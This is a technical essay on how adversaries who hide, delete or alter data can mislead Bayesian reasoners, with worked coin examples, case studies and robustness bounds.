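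The soil samples come from the banks of the Meuse. Naveiro and colleagues imagine a regulator who might restrict building on land that floods often if flooding goes with higher zinc levels, and a developer who wants to prevent this. Deleting the 20 samples that most supported the effect when scored one at a time left a middle estimate of 0.27 and an interval still above zero. The attack in the table, one of the most effective of several runs, included only eight of those 20 samples. It did better because it accounted for how the samples combined with the other variables and with neighbouring samples along the river.

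In the radon case, a regulator has to decide whether to order work to lower the radon level in a new Lake County home. The work costs 2,000. Under the clean posterior, the expected health cost of doing nothing is about 2,188, so the regulator should order the work. The adversary could not delete any homes in Lake County, but it deleted seven in five other counties. Because the model estimates each county partly from the others, these deletions lowered the expected health cost to 1,976, which is less than the cost of the work. Most of the change came from a lower estimate of Lake County's typical radon level, and the rest from a smaller estimate of how much homes vary.

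Naveiro and colleagues chose Lake County because the decision there was close. With the clean data, the margin was about 9% of the expected cost, and six deletions still did not reverse the decision. The case shows that a few deletions from data that seem irrelevant to a close decision can flip it, but not that seven deletions would flip a decision with a wide margin.

In all four cases, the adversary has seen the data and knows the reasoner's prior and likelihood. In the radon case, the adversary also knows the costs. A real adversary may know less, but not knowing the prior seems to matter little. When Carreau and colleagues computed the Boston attack using the wrong prior, the attack still lowered the effect of rooms to between 0.5 and 0.9. They did not test an adversary who was wrong about the likelihood.

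The reasoner's prior can offer some protection. Carreau and colleagues repeated the Boston attack against a prior centred on an effect of 3.0 with a variance of 0.01, and the posterior mean fell only to about 1.4 to 1.6. This prior was already close to what the clean data showed. An equally firm prior centred on a wrong value would also resist an attack, but it would resist clean data too.

An adversary may also want to change how sure the reasoner is. A company that can't make a harmful product look safe, for example, might settle for making people less sure that it's harmful. In a simulation with 100 observations, Carreau and colleagues doubled the posterior standard deviation of a slope by making 25 changes. Naveiro and colleagues used 200 observations and up to 100 changes, and increased a posterior variance from 0.014 to between 0.22 and 0.28 while the mean moved by no more than about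 0.15.

Carreau and colleagues point out two problems with deleting duplicates as a defence against copying. Real data often contain genuine duplicates, which the reasoner would lose, and an adversary can switch to deleting data, which is much harder to detect.

### Why weak signals in noisy data are the easiest to reverse

The microcredit trial was by far the largest of the four data sets, yet the adversary had to change the smallest share of it. An example with two pairs of coins shows why a large sample gives less protection than one might expect.

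Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 1/3 and the rival hypothesis is 2/3. There are about twice as many tails as heads, so an adversary must delete half the tails, or a third of all the tosses, to bring the reasoner back to even odds. If the probability is instead 49% and the rival hypothesis is 51%, tails outnumber heads by only about 2% of the tosses, and deleting that many tails is enough.

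The share of tosses the adversary has to hide depends only on how lopsided the tosses are, so it stays at 2% however many there are. With 10,000 tosses, the full data favor the true coin by about 11.5 bits, or odds of about 3,000 to one. With a million tosses, they favor it by about 1,154 bits, and the reasoner is practically certain. In both cases, deleting 2% of the tosses cancels the evidence, and deleting 4% produces equally strong evidence for the wrong coin.

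Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, study the same problem without an adversary. They look for the smallest share of a study's data whose removal would change its conclusion. Checking every possible set of records would take too long. There are over a billion ways to drop four records from 400, and checking them at one second each would take more than 33 years. Instead, they estimate how much the result would change if each record had slightly less weight, and add up these estimates for the most influential records. They can then rerun the analysis without those records to confirm the change.

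By their approximation, dropping a share α of the data can reverse a conclusion when

signal / noise ≤ shape

The signal is the distance the estimate has to move, for example to reach zero. The noise is the standard error (the usual measure of an estimate's uncertainty) multiplied by the square root of the number of records. The shape depends on α and on how the influence is spread among the records. When α is 1%, the shape is about 0.027 if the influences follow a bell curve, and at most about 0.1 however they are spread.

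The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, but the noise and the shape of the influence distribution approach fixed values. If the influences follow a bell curve, dropping 1% of 10,000 records can erase an estimate up to 2.7 standard errors from zero. Dropping 1% of a million records can erase one up to 27 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would consider beyond dispute. Weak signals in noisy data are therefore the easiest to reverse, and a small standard error doesn't show that an estimate is safe from this kind of removal.

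The microcredit trial fits this pattern. Broderick and colleagues used ordinary regression to estimate microcredit's effect on profit at -4.55 dollars every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. The ratio of signal to noise is only about 0.006. Dropping one household out of about 16,500 changed the estimate to 0.4, and dropping 15 changed it to 7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, a clearly positive effect.

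The outlier is only part of the explanation. If the influences had followed a bell curve with the same noise, dropping about 30 households would have been enough to change the sign. Broderick and colleagues also show that this sensitivity can occur when the statistical model is exactly right and the data contain nothing abnormal. Collecting more data of the same kind can't remove it.

The clean microcredit result was also especially fragile because it found no clear effect in either direction. An adversary only has to move the estimate by a few standard errors to make such a result significant, and in a large sample that is a tiny distance. Broderick and colleagues prove that, for any fixed share of the data, dropping that share can overturn a finding of "no significant effect" once the sample is large enough. A clear effect can survive the same removal if it is large compared with the noise.

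Simulations of the attacks support this. Carreau and colleagues let an adversary make ten changes to 100 observations with a true slope of 0.3. The attack had almost no effect when the noise was low, but with a noise standard deviation of 1 it reduced the average slope estimate to about 0.05. Naveiro and colleagues used the same noise level with 200 observations and a slope of about 2, and their adversary needed about 100 changes to bring the estimate to zero.

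Published results vary just as much in how easily dropping data can overturn them. In a study of the Oregon Medicaid programme, which gave low-income adults access to health insurance, Broderick and colleagues could reverse the sign of some health effects by dropping less than 1% of the data. Some of the other results they examined held even when 5% or 10% was dropped. A Bayesian analysis that combined seven microcredit trials was also sensitive to dropped data. *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* (2024) extends this check to Bayesian analyses that approximate the posterior by drawing random samples from it, as most complex ones do.

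When a result fails the check, Broderick and colleagues advise researchers to be more careful about applying it to other populations, but they don't suggest throwing it out. Failing the check shows only that a small amount of tampering would have been enough, not that anyone tampered with the data.

Passing the check does not prove honesty either. In the example where the adversary picks 100 tosses with 70 heads out of 2,000, a reasoner who runs the check finds that they would have to drop 40 of the 100 tosses to get back to even odds. This is unusually robust by the standards of published studies, but the adversary created that robustness entirely by choosing which tosses to show. The check only covers deletions from the shown data, so it misses the evidence for the true coin in the 1,900 hidden tosses.

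## Updating on the adversary's choice as well as the data

The tosses an adversary shows depend on all the tosses they had to choose from, including the hidden ones. A reasoner who knows the selection rule can work out how likely the adversary was to show exactly these data under each hypothesis, and update on those probabilities.

### The clever arguer

Yudkowsky's essay on the Read the Sequences website describes a clever arguer trying to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer can't lie but can leave things out. The arguer mentions that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds are more likely than empty boxes to have one. If the reasoner updates on each such statement without accounting for the arguer's choice to mention it, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make the reasoner believe anything.

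This conflicts with a basic rule of probability, conservation of expected evidence. Before hearing a report, a reasoner can list every report r that might come and the posterior each would produce. The average of these posteriors, weighted by the probability of each report, has to equal the prior:

Σ P(r) × P(h | r) = Σ P(h and r) = P(h)

A reasoner who expects the arguer to raise their confidence on average should already be more confident. If a long list of signs would raise the probability of a diamond, a short list must lower it.

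This worked example has five possible signs. Each is present with probability 2/3 if the box holds a diamond and 1/3 if it is empty. The reasoner starts at even odds and knows that the arguer will name every sign that is present and then stop.

| Signs named | Probability of a diamond, if the arguer may go on | Probability of a diamond, if the arguer has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
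| 1 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Yudkowsky described this pattern in a comment on the LessWrong version of the essay. The probability rises with each point, because each one shows that the arguer had at least that many. It drops when the arguer finishes, because there are no more to come. Another commenter imagined that lightning kills the arguer before the first point. The probability should then stay at almost exactly 1/2, since lightning doesn't depend on how many signs the box has. An interruption after three signs would likewise leave it at 0.79 instead of 0.67.

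Taken at face value, the three signs are worth three bits, which would give a probability of 0.89. The two missing signs subtract two bits. That leaves one bit of evidence, so ignoring the arguer would also be a mistake. Yudkowsky warns that people can use "that argument was filtered" as an excuse to dismiss anything they dislike. He adds that someone annoyed by an opposing argument probably already knows their own side's best arguments, and so has no reason to infer that the opponent is hiding new ones.

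### Adding up the data the adversary might have had

Let D be the full data, and let s(r | D) be the probability that the adversary gives report r when holding D. The probability of the report under a hypothesis h is

P(r | h) = Σ P(D | h) × s(r | D)

where the sum runs over every set of full data that could have led to the report. The reasoner then applies Bayes' rule to P(r | h). The formula also covers an adversary who alters data, because r doesn't have to be a part of D.

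Yudkowsky's essay has an example in which someone tosses a coin ten times and says that the 4th, 6th and 9th tosses landed heads. He says the posterior "could be almost anything", depending on how the speaker chose what to report. With the 1/3 and 2/3 coins, three possible rules give these results:

| Speaker's rule | Evidence for the 2/3 coin |
|---|---|
| Pick three tosses in advance and say how they landed | +3 bits |
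| If there are at least three heads, name three of them at random | +0.5 bits |
| Name every head | -4 bits |

Under the last rule, the report implies that the other seven tosses were tails. Under the middle rule, it implies only that at least three tosses were heads, which is almost certain with the 2/3 coin and has probability 0.70 with the 1/3 coin.

The Monty Hall problem works the same way. A contestant picks door 1 of three, and the host opens door 2, which is empty. If the host always opens an empty door that the contestant didn't pick, the prize is behind door 3 with probability 2/3. If the host always opens door 2 whatever is behind it, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely. If the host opens a door only when the contestant has picked the right one, the prize is certainly behind door 1.

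### The best of two tosses

Suppose a seller wants a buyer to believe that a coin lands heads with probability 2/3, when the probability is actually 1/3. In each round, the seller tosses the coin twice in private and shows the buyer one of the tosses, choosing a head if there is one. The buyer therefore sees a head in 5/9 of the rounds.

A buyer who updates at face value adds one bit for each head and subtracts one for each tail. On average, this moves them 5/9 - 4/9 = 1/9 of a bit per round towards the wrong coin. After 360 rounds, they have about 40 bits of evidence for it.

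A buyer who knows the seller's rule uses the probabilities of the reports. As in the earlier example of an adversary who reports one of two tosses, a head has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, or 0.68 bits. The seller shows a tail only when both tosses were tails, which has probability 1/9 with one coin and 4/9 with the other. A tail therefore counts for -2 bits, the same as seeing both tosses. The average change per round is

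5/9 × 0.68 - 4/9 × 2 = -0.51 bits

which is 0.51 bits towards the truth. Seeing both tosses would give 0.67 bits per round. After 360 rounds, the buyer who knows the rule has about 184 bits of evidence for the right coin, and full data would have given 240. The seller has made the buyer learn about a quarter more slowly but can't stop them from learning.

### Two guarantees

A reasoner with a correct model of the selection rule is unlikely to be badly misled. The probability that the reports ever favour a given false hypothesis over the true one by a likelihood ratio of k or more is at most 1/k, however long the adversary keeps reporting. The proof is the same as for an adversary who can only decide when to stop, with reports in place of observations. In the best-of-two example, the chance that the seller's reports ever give the informed buyer 40 bits of evidence for the wrong coin is at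 most one in a trillion.

The other guarantee is that, on average, the KL divergence from the clean posterior to the reasoner's posterior equals the information that the adversary withheld.

To prove this, write the divergence for one set of full data D and one report r:

divergence = Σ P(h | D) × [log₂ P(h | D) - log₂ P(h | r)]

Now average over every D and r, weighted by how likely they are to occur together. The first term becomes minus the reasoner's average remaining uncertainty after seeing the full data. The second becomes their average remaining uncertainty after seeing only the report. Here "uncertainty" means entropy, the average of log₂(1 / probability). So

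average divergence = uncertainty after the report - uncertainty after the full data

The right-hand side is the information in the full data minus the information in the report.

In one round of the best-of-two example with even prior odds, the buyer starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Seeing both tosses reduces this to 0.846 bits on average, and seeing only the seller's choice reduces it to 0.895 bits. The difference of 0.049 bits is the information the seller withheld. It is also the average divergence from the posterior given both tosses to the correct posterior given the report, and no way of updating on the report can achieve a lower average. For a buyer who updates at face value, the average divergence is 0.073 bits. The extra 0.024 bits is the average divergence from the correct posterior given the report to the face-value posterior.

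An adversary can't withhold more information than the reasoner lacked to begin with. With two equally likely coins, the average divergence is at most one bit, however many tosses the adversary hides. The adversary who would have shown 70 heads in 100 tosses with either coin withholds almost the whole bit. That is far less than the divergence of about 40 bits between the face-value posterior and the clean one.

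This average can be small even when rare cases have large errors. If the prior probability of the 2/3 coin is one in a thousand and the adversary reveals nothing, the average divergence is about 0.01 bits, but the divergence when the coin is the 2/3 coin is about 10 bits.

The identity also requires that the adversary, who may know all the data, know nothing else about which hypothesis is true. In the formula, s(r | D) must not depend on h. Otherwise, the report can contain information that the full data lack. For example, if the adversary chooses how many tosses to show based on which coin it is, a reasoner who knows this rule ends up better informed than the clean posterior would make them, so the distance from the clean posterior no longer measures harm. The 1/k bound holds without this condition, as long as the reasoner includes any dependence on h when calculating the probability of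 each report.

### Getting the selection rule from the adversary's aims

Adversaries rarely reveal their selection rule, but the reasoner may know what they want. In the best-of-two example, suppose the buyer knows only that the seller wants them to believe the coin is the 2/3 coin. When the two tosses differ, the seller can show either. Whatever the buyer assumes about how the seller chooses, a head is evidence for the 2/3 coin and a tail is evidence against it. The seller therefore does best by always showing the head, and a buyer who works this out gets the correct likelihood ratios. This is an equilibrium, because neither could do better by changing their behaviour alone.

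The same reasoning applies to sellers who say nothing. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* gives an example with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the silent students average 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 have a reason to reveal theirs too. This continues until only the students at the very bottom have nothing to gain from revealing theirs.

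To prove that nothing else is stable, suppose sellers with a value below T stay silent. A seller whose value is exactly T must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so the buyer's estimate for silent sellers must be T. But that estimate is the average of values below T, which is less than T unless T is the lowest possible value. Economists call this "unraveling" and trace it to Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In Milgrom's model, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds is bad for the product.

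If unraveling is complete, the buyer ends up with the clean posterior, so the adversary's power to hide data does no harm. But complete unraveling requires that the seller is certain to have evidence, that the buyer knows this, that the seller can prove the evidence is real, and that showing it costs nothing.

If showing the evidence costs c, a seller whose value is exactly at the threshold T does equally well by showing it or staying silent, so T - c must equal the average of the values below T. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. A cost of 0.1 therefore keeps every seller with a value below 0.2 silent.

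Sellers may also stay silent if buyers can't be sure they have evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to release forecasts that would change their firm's share price but not its earnings, and answered that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, extended the model. A manager with bad news can pass for one with no news, so only some managers disclose.

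Let p be the probability that the seller has no evidence, μ the average value, and F(t) the probability that the value is below t. Smith shows that the threshold T satisfies

p × (μ - T) = (1 - p) × ∫ F(t) dt

where the integral runs from the lowest value to T. Suppose the value is uniform on 0 to 1 and the seller has evidence half the time. The equation becomes 1/2 - T = T²/2, so T = √2 - 1, or about 0.414. Sellers hide values below 0.414, and buyers who hear nothing estimate the value at 0.414.

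About 29% of the silent sellers in this example are hiding bad news, and the other 71% have no evidence. The buyer's average estimate over all sellers is still 0.5, as conservation of expected evidence requires. The sellers who hide bad news gain only at the expense of honest sellers without evidence, whom the buyer values at 0.414 instead of 0.5.

Even a small doubt about whether the seller has evidence strongly affects the threshold. If only one seller in a hundred has none, the threshold is still about 0.09.

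A buyer who wants to avoid overpaying can use the equilibrium estimate of 0.414 without knowing which values sellers hide, as long as the buyer is right about p and the distribution of values. Smith cites a result by Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer that the equilibrium estimate is the lowest average value that silent sellers could have under any disclosure rule. If sellers hide some other set of values, the true average for silent sellers is 0.414 or more.

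These models depend on knowing what the seller wants. They usually assume that managers care only about the short-term share price, and Smith reports that such models can't explain how often managers announce bad news. Managers may do so to build a reputation for openness or to avoid being sued. A buyer who overlooks these motives will infer too much from some silences and too little from others.

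### Several senders with different aims

A reasoner who hears from adversaries with opposing aims may need to know less about each of them. Suppose two sellers see the same two tosses. One shows a head if there is one, and the other shows a tail if there is one. If the tosses match, both sellers have to show the same result, and otherwise one shows a head and the other a tail. The two reports therefore always contain as many heads as the two tosses did. A buyer who naively counts the reports as two separate tosses gets exactly the posterior she would have reached by seeing both tosses herself, without knowing either seller's rule.

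With three tosses per round, the sellers no longer reveal everything, because two heads and a tail produce the same reports as one head and two tails. But the naive buyer still moves towards the truth, by about 0.52 bits per round with the 1/3 coin, compared with 1 bit from seeing all three tosses. If both sellers wanted the buyer to believe in the 2/3 coin, they could show the same head, and the naive buyer would count it twice.

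Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and knows both the relevant variables and what the parties want, because a single party's silence is then informative enough. If the decision maker lacks this knowledge or sophistication, competition is not generally sufficient, though it helps when the parties' interests are opposed enough, as in the example with two tosses.

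Yudkowsky notes that the legal system assumes it is easier to find two biased people than one unbiased one. He thinks two clever arguers are almost as good as one curious inquirer if there are only two possible answers. But many questions have more than two, and the arguers may have no reason to present evidence for an answer that neither of them wants.

### When selected data are better than random data

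An adversary's choice is often at least as informative as a random sample of the same size to a reasoner who knows how the adversary chose. In the best-of-two example, the informed buyer moves towards the truth by 0.51 bits per round if the coin is the 1/3 coin and by 0.38 bits if it is the 2/3 coin. One random toss per round would give 0.33 bits for either coin.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random sample with the highest observations from a larger pool of known size. Its examples include a researcher who gives a new treatment to the healthiest patients, and an exam that lets candidates choose which questions to answer. The result of the comparison depends on the shape of the noise distribution.

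In this example, the true value is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the reasoner must decide which it is after seeing one noisy measurement. Each entry is the chance of a wrong answer when the reasoner knows how the measurement was chosen and uses the best cutoff.

| Noise | One random measurement | The highest of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 31% | 19% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 18% | 31% |

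With normal noise, the highest of ten measurements varies less than a single random one, so it is easier to tell which true value produced it. Exponential noise is never negative, so any measurement below 1 proves that the true value is 0. When the true value is 0, a random measurement is often below 1, but someone who shows the highest of ten almost never shows one that low.

Di Tillio and colleagues give an exact condition for when a larger pool makes a single selected observation more informative. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is below x, and plot log(-log F(x)) against x. A larger pool always makes the observation more informative if the curve bends downwards, as with normal noise, and always less informative if it bends upwards, as with exponential noise. The curve is straight only for the Gumbel distribution, where the size of the pool makes no difference.

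With normal noise, the highest observation from an unlimited pool reveals the true value completely. But other kinds of selection can make data less informative than a random sample, even with normal noise. Di Tillio and colleagues find that this happens when the reasoner sees only observations above a fixed cutoff.

The reasoner also has to know the size of the pool. *Biased information as anti-information* (2012), a set of informal notes on Gwern Branwen's website, has an example in which the strengths of arguments follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.2 and a mean of 1.05 if a claim is true and 0.95 if it is false. A supporter of the claim presents their four best arguments, with strengths of 1.10, 1.09, 1.08 and 1.07.

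At face value, these arguments have a likelihood ratio of 2.34 in favour of the claim. But each argument that the supporter left out must have a ratio below 1.07. An argument is that weak with probability 0.54 if the claim is true and 0.73 if it is false, so each omitted argument multiplies the overall ratio by 0.74. If the supporter had six arguments in total, the overall ratio is 1.29, which still favours the claim. The break-even point is about seven arguments, and if the supporter had ten, the ratio is 0.40, so the same four arguments are evidence against the claim.

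### Putting a prior on the adversary's aims

Adversarial risk analysis drops the equilibrium models' assumption that each side knows what the other wants and believes. According to *Insider threat modeling* (2019), David Ríos Insua and colleagues proposed the method in 2009 because game theory assumes too much common knowledge and ordinary risk analysis can't model an intelligent opponent. Analysts have since applied it to problems such as piracy, counter-terrorism and computer security.

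*Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) lists several objections to relying on equilibria. Adversaries conceal their aims, people often don't behave as game theory prescribes, and a game can have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them. Using game theory also tends to lead to expensive protection against the most damaging attack, although many opponents are less ruthless or calculating than this assumes. Banks and colleagues concede that none of these objections is decisive and that their own method also takes considerable effort.

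They divide the reasoner's uncertainty into three parts, which they illustrate with a sealed-bid auction for a rare book. A bidder named Daphne may not know the book's condition, so she is unsure what she would gain by winning. She doesn't know how much her rival, Apollo, values the book or how much money he has. She also doesn't know how he decides what to bid. He might calculate an equilibrium, bid a fraction of what the book is worth to him, or try to predict her bid.

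The method models the problem from Daphne's point of view and treats everything she doesn't know about Apollo as random. She draws a possible Apollo from her prior, with particular aims, beliefs and ways of deciding, and works out what he would do. She repeats this many times. The share of simulated Apollos who choose each action becomes her probability for that action, and she then makes the decision with the highest expected value.

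If Apollo is also trying to predict Daphne, she has to model his model of her, and so on. Banks and colleagues cite experiments in which people rarely go beyond two steps of this reasoning, except in highly structured games such as chess.

The same simulation can supply s(r | D). For each possible set of full data, the reasoner works out which report each simulated adversary would give, and uses the share of adversaries giving each report as the selection rule. Suppose the buyer in the best-of-two example thinks there is a 1/2 chance that the seller favours the 2/3 coin, a 1/4 chance that they favour the 1/3 coin, and a 1/4 chance that they pick a toss at random. When the tosses differ, the seller then shows a head with probability 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. A head is worth 0.89 bits and a tail -1.14 bits, which is closer to face value than the 0.68 and -2 bits for a seller who certainly favours the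 2/3 coin.

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, apply the idea to an adversary who alters the input to a predictive model. The model is trained on clean data, but at prediction time it receives an altered input x′ instead of the true input x. Arce and colleagues describe the adversary by a probability distribution over x′ for each x, which plays the role of s(r | D). To make a prediction, they average the model's predictions for every x that might have led to x′, weighting each prediction by the probability of its x given x′.

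In the simplest version, the possible true inputs are the training examples, and each example's weight is proportional to the probability that the adversary would have turned it into x′. This requires storing all the training data. A bigger difficulty is that the probability often has no formula, because many attacks are search procedures, and the reasoner can run them but can't calculate their output probabilities.

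Arce and colleagues therefore also propose simulating the adversary during training, so that the model learns to predict well from altered inputs. With one known attack instead of a distribution of attacks, and a single best estimate of the model, this becomes adversarial training, a standard defence that prepares a model for the worst attack it can find. They report that training on a distribution of attacks can also protect against types of attack not used in training.

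Often there is no record of past attacks on which to base a prior over adversaries. Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa (2018), in *Statistical Decision Making for Authentication and Intrusion Detection*, study a system that has to decide whether a person using an access card is its owner. It has plenty of data on how legitimate users behave but none on impostors. Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa use the behaviour of other legitimate users as a prior for the impostor. They then update this prior on the same observations they are trying to classify, as if an impostor had certainly produced them.

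This method deliberately uses the data twice, because doing so can only raise the calculated probability of an attack. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds of impostor, who would produce the observed behaviour with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, while the owner would produce it with probability 0.5. At even prior odds, ordinary updating gives a 0.50 probability of an attack. After the extra update, the impostor's probability of producing the behaviour rises from 0.5 to 0.68, and the probability of an attack rises to 0.58. Dimitrakakis and Mitrokotsa prove that the result is an upper bound on the probability from ordinary updating with the same prior. In their simulations, the method made fewer errors than using the prior alone. However, the bound is subjective and does not protect against an impostor whom the prior describes badly.

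If the same adversary reports many times, the reasoner can also learn about the adversary's aims from the reports. In the best-of-two example, the two coins and three possible motives make six combinations, each with a different long-run share of heads, from 1/9 to 8/9. A buyer who watches long enough will learn both the coin and the motive, even with a poor prior, as long as that prior gave the true combination some probability.

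But this depends on there being only a few possible motives. Suppose that, when the tosses differ, the seller shows a head with some fixed probability anywhere from 0 to 1. If half of the reports are heads in the long run, this probability is 1/8 for the 2/3 coin and 7/8 for the 1/3 coin. Both explanations fit the reports equally well. A buyer who starts with even odds on the coins and considers 7/8 nine times as likely as 1/8 will end up at about nine to one for the 1/3 coin. More rounds won't change these odds, because they come entirely from the buyer's prior about the seller.

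## Limits on the adversary and the bounds they give

A buyer who can't work out what a seller wants may still know how much of the evidence the seller could have influenced. For example, an auditor may have traced most of the records to their source, or the seller may have had access to only a few of them. Such a limit bounds the error from taking the evidence at face value, whatever the seller's aims.

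### A budget of altered observations

Suppose that no observation carries more than M bits of evidence in either direction, and that the adversary may replace at most k observations. Replacing one observation removes at most M bits from one side and adds at most M bits to the other, so it moves the log-odds by at most 2M. For all k replacements together,

|face-value log-odds - clean log-odds| ≤ 2kM

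If the adversary may only delete or add observations, each change moves the log-odds by at most M, and the bound is kM. An extra copy of an observation counts as an addition, so this bound covers the budget that Carreau and colleagues give their attacker.

The adversary reaches the first bound when every observation they remove carried M bits of evidence for one hypothesis and every replacement carries M bits for the other. For example, changing a tail to a head always moves the coin's log-odds by the full two bits.

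In this example, the reasoner sees 100 tosses with 70 heads and knows that the adversary replaced at most 10. The shown tosses give 40 bits of evidence for the 2/3 coin, so the unaltered tosses give between 20 and 60 bits. At even prior odds, the reasoner can be sure that the posterior from the unaltered tosses favours the 2/3 coin by at least a million to one. If the adversary could have replaced 20 tosses, the lower bound would be zero bits.

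When the adversary can hide data, the reasoner needs to know how many observations could be missing. If the adversary shows 100 tosses out of 2,000, the bound puts the clean log-odds between -1,860 and +1,940 bits. The actual figure, -666 bits, is within this range, but the range is too wide to be useful.

An audit can supply a limit on the share of false records. Suppose the reasoner picks 100 of the shown records at random, checks them against their source and finds no errors. If 3% or more of the shown records were false, the chance of finding no errors would be less than 5%. The reasoner might therefore take 3% as the limit, but the audit gives no information about records that the adversary left out.

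The bound also fails when M has no limit, as with normally distributed measurements. If the adversary can only add records, the clean data are the shown data minus at most k records, so the reasoner can still search for the k records whose removal changes the conclusion most. Broderick and colleagues approximate this search. For posteriors computed by random sampling, *Sensitivity of MCMC-based analyses to small-data removal* also estimates how much the sampling distorts the answer.

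### The share of tosses that cancels the evidence

With the 1/3 coin, each untouched toss gives an average of 1/3 of a bit of evidence for the truth. Replacing a share ε of the tosses can shift that average by 2ε bits, so replacing one sixth of them cancels the evidence. In 2,000 tosses, the adversary would have to turn about 333 tails into heads. An adversary who can only delete tosses would have to delete twice as many.

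One sixth is also the budget at which a reasoner who knows only the budget can't learn anything by any method. If an adversary changes a sixth of the tosses from tails to heads when the coin is the 1/3 coin, and from heads to tails when it is the 2/3 coin, half of the shown tosses are heads either way. Knowing the adversary's aims would still help. If the reasoner knew that this adversary always adds heads, a record with half heads would point to the 1/3 coin, because the 2/3 coin would show five heads in six.

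The threshold is higher for an adversary who can't choose which tosses to replace or who doesn't know which coin is being tossed. The table gives the share of tosses each adversary must replace to make both coins look fair.

| What the adversary can do | Share needed |
|---|---|
| See every toss and choose which to replace | 1/6 |
| Replace a random share of the tosses, knowing which coin it is | 1/4 |
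| Replace a random share of the tosses, knowing only how each of those tosses landed | 1/2 |

In the second row, the share is the contamination fraction of the standard model. In the third row, the adversary's best plan is to reverse every toss they control. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) finds the same threshold of one half for a network of sensors that report to a central computer. An adversary who controls half the sensors can make the reports equally likely under both hypotheses, so the computer can do no better than decide from its prior.

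### Many hypotheses

When there are more than two hypotheses, a similar bound holds for the whole posterior. Suppose that changing the data from D to D′ changes log P(D | h) by at most c for every hypothesis h. The log posterior is

log posterior of h = log prior of h + log P(D | h) - log Z(D)

where the normalising constant Z(D) is the sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses.

The prior doesn't change, and the log-likelihood changes by at most c. Every term in Z(D) changes by a factor of at most 2^c, so their sum does too, and log Z(D) changes by at most c. The log posterior of any hypothesis therefore changes by at most 2c. The KL divergence between the two posteriors is an average of such changes, so it is at most 2c, whichever order they are taken in.

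The log posterior of a very improbable hypothesis rises by almost the full 2c if its log-likelihood rises by c while the leading hypothesis's falls by c.

The bound on the KL divergence is often much looser. Replacing one tail with a head changes each coin's log-likelihood by one bit, so the bound is two bits. If the replacement moves the probability of the 2/3 coin from 1/3 to 2/3, the divergence is 1/3 of a bit. But for large attacks, the bound can be close to the actual divergence. If the adversary changes 353 of the 2,000 tosses from tails to heads, the bound is 706 bits, and the divergence from the altered posterior to the clean one is about 666 bits.

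Dimitrakakis, Nelson and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling*, prove the bound for any measure of distance between data sets. They assume that each unit of distance changes every log-likelihood by at most L, so the KL divergence is at most 2L times the distance. If the distance is the number of altered records, a limit on it is a budget like the one above.

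The distance can also measure how far the adversary moved the values. Suppose the data are exponentially distributed waiting times, and every hypothesis puts the rate at two events per hour or less. Moving one recorded time by t hours changes its log-likelihood by at most 2t in natural logarithms. If the adversary's changes add up to half an hour, no log posterior can move by more than about 2.9 bits, even if the adversary changed every record.

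The size of L depends on which hypotheses the reasoner considers. Dimitrakakis and colleagues use a grid of possible coins, for which L is the logarithm of one over the spacing. L is about 3.3 bits when the probabilities of heads are 0.1 apart and 6.6 bits when they are 0.01 apart. It is larger for a finer grid because that grid includes coins that almost never land heads, and one false head counts heavily against them. If the reasoner considers every possible probability, L is infinite.

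A second bound, proved for such cases, requires only that the prior put little weight on the most sensitive hypotheses. Its constant includes the best hypothesis's likelihood divided by the average likelihood under the prior, so it can be very large. For a coin that could have any probability of heads, the constant grows with the number of tosses.

The actual damage can be much smaller. For example, suppose the reasoner has a uniform prior over the coin's probability of heads, and the clean data are 100 tails. The adversary changes one tail to a head. This divides the posterior density at a heads probability of one in a million by about 10,000, but the KL divergence from the clean posterior to the altered one is only about 0.84 bits.

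The reasoner can also make L smaller by excluding extreme hypotheses from the prior. This makes the posterior more stable, but a reasoner who excludes every heads probability below 0.1 can't discover that a coin lands heads one time in a thousand. Dimitrakakis and colleagues bound the resulting loss by an amount that grows with the prior probability of the excluded hypotheses.

### The link to differential privacy

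Differential privacy protects people whose records are in a database. A randomised procedure is differentially private at level ε if replacing any one record changes the probability of every possible output by a factor of at most e^ε. Someone who sees the output can then learn little about any one person. An adversary who falsifies one record also can't change the probability of any output by more than this factor.

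Bayesian updating can have this property without any added noise. Suppose the reasoner draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and announces it. By the argument above, replacing one record changes the probability of each announcement by a factor of at most 2^(2L), with L in bits. For the two coins, L is one bit, so the bound is 4. Announcing N independent draws weakens the guarantee by raising the bound to the power N.

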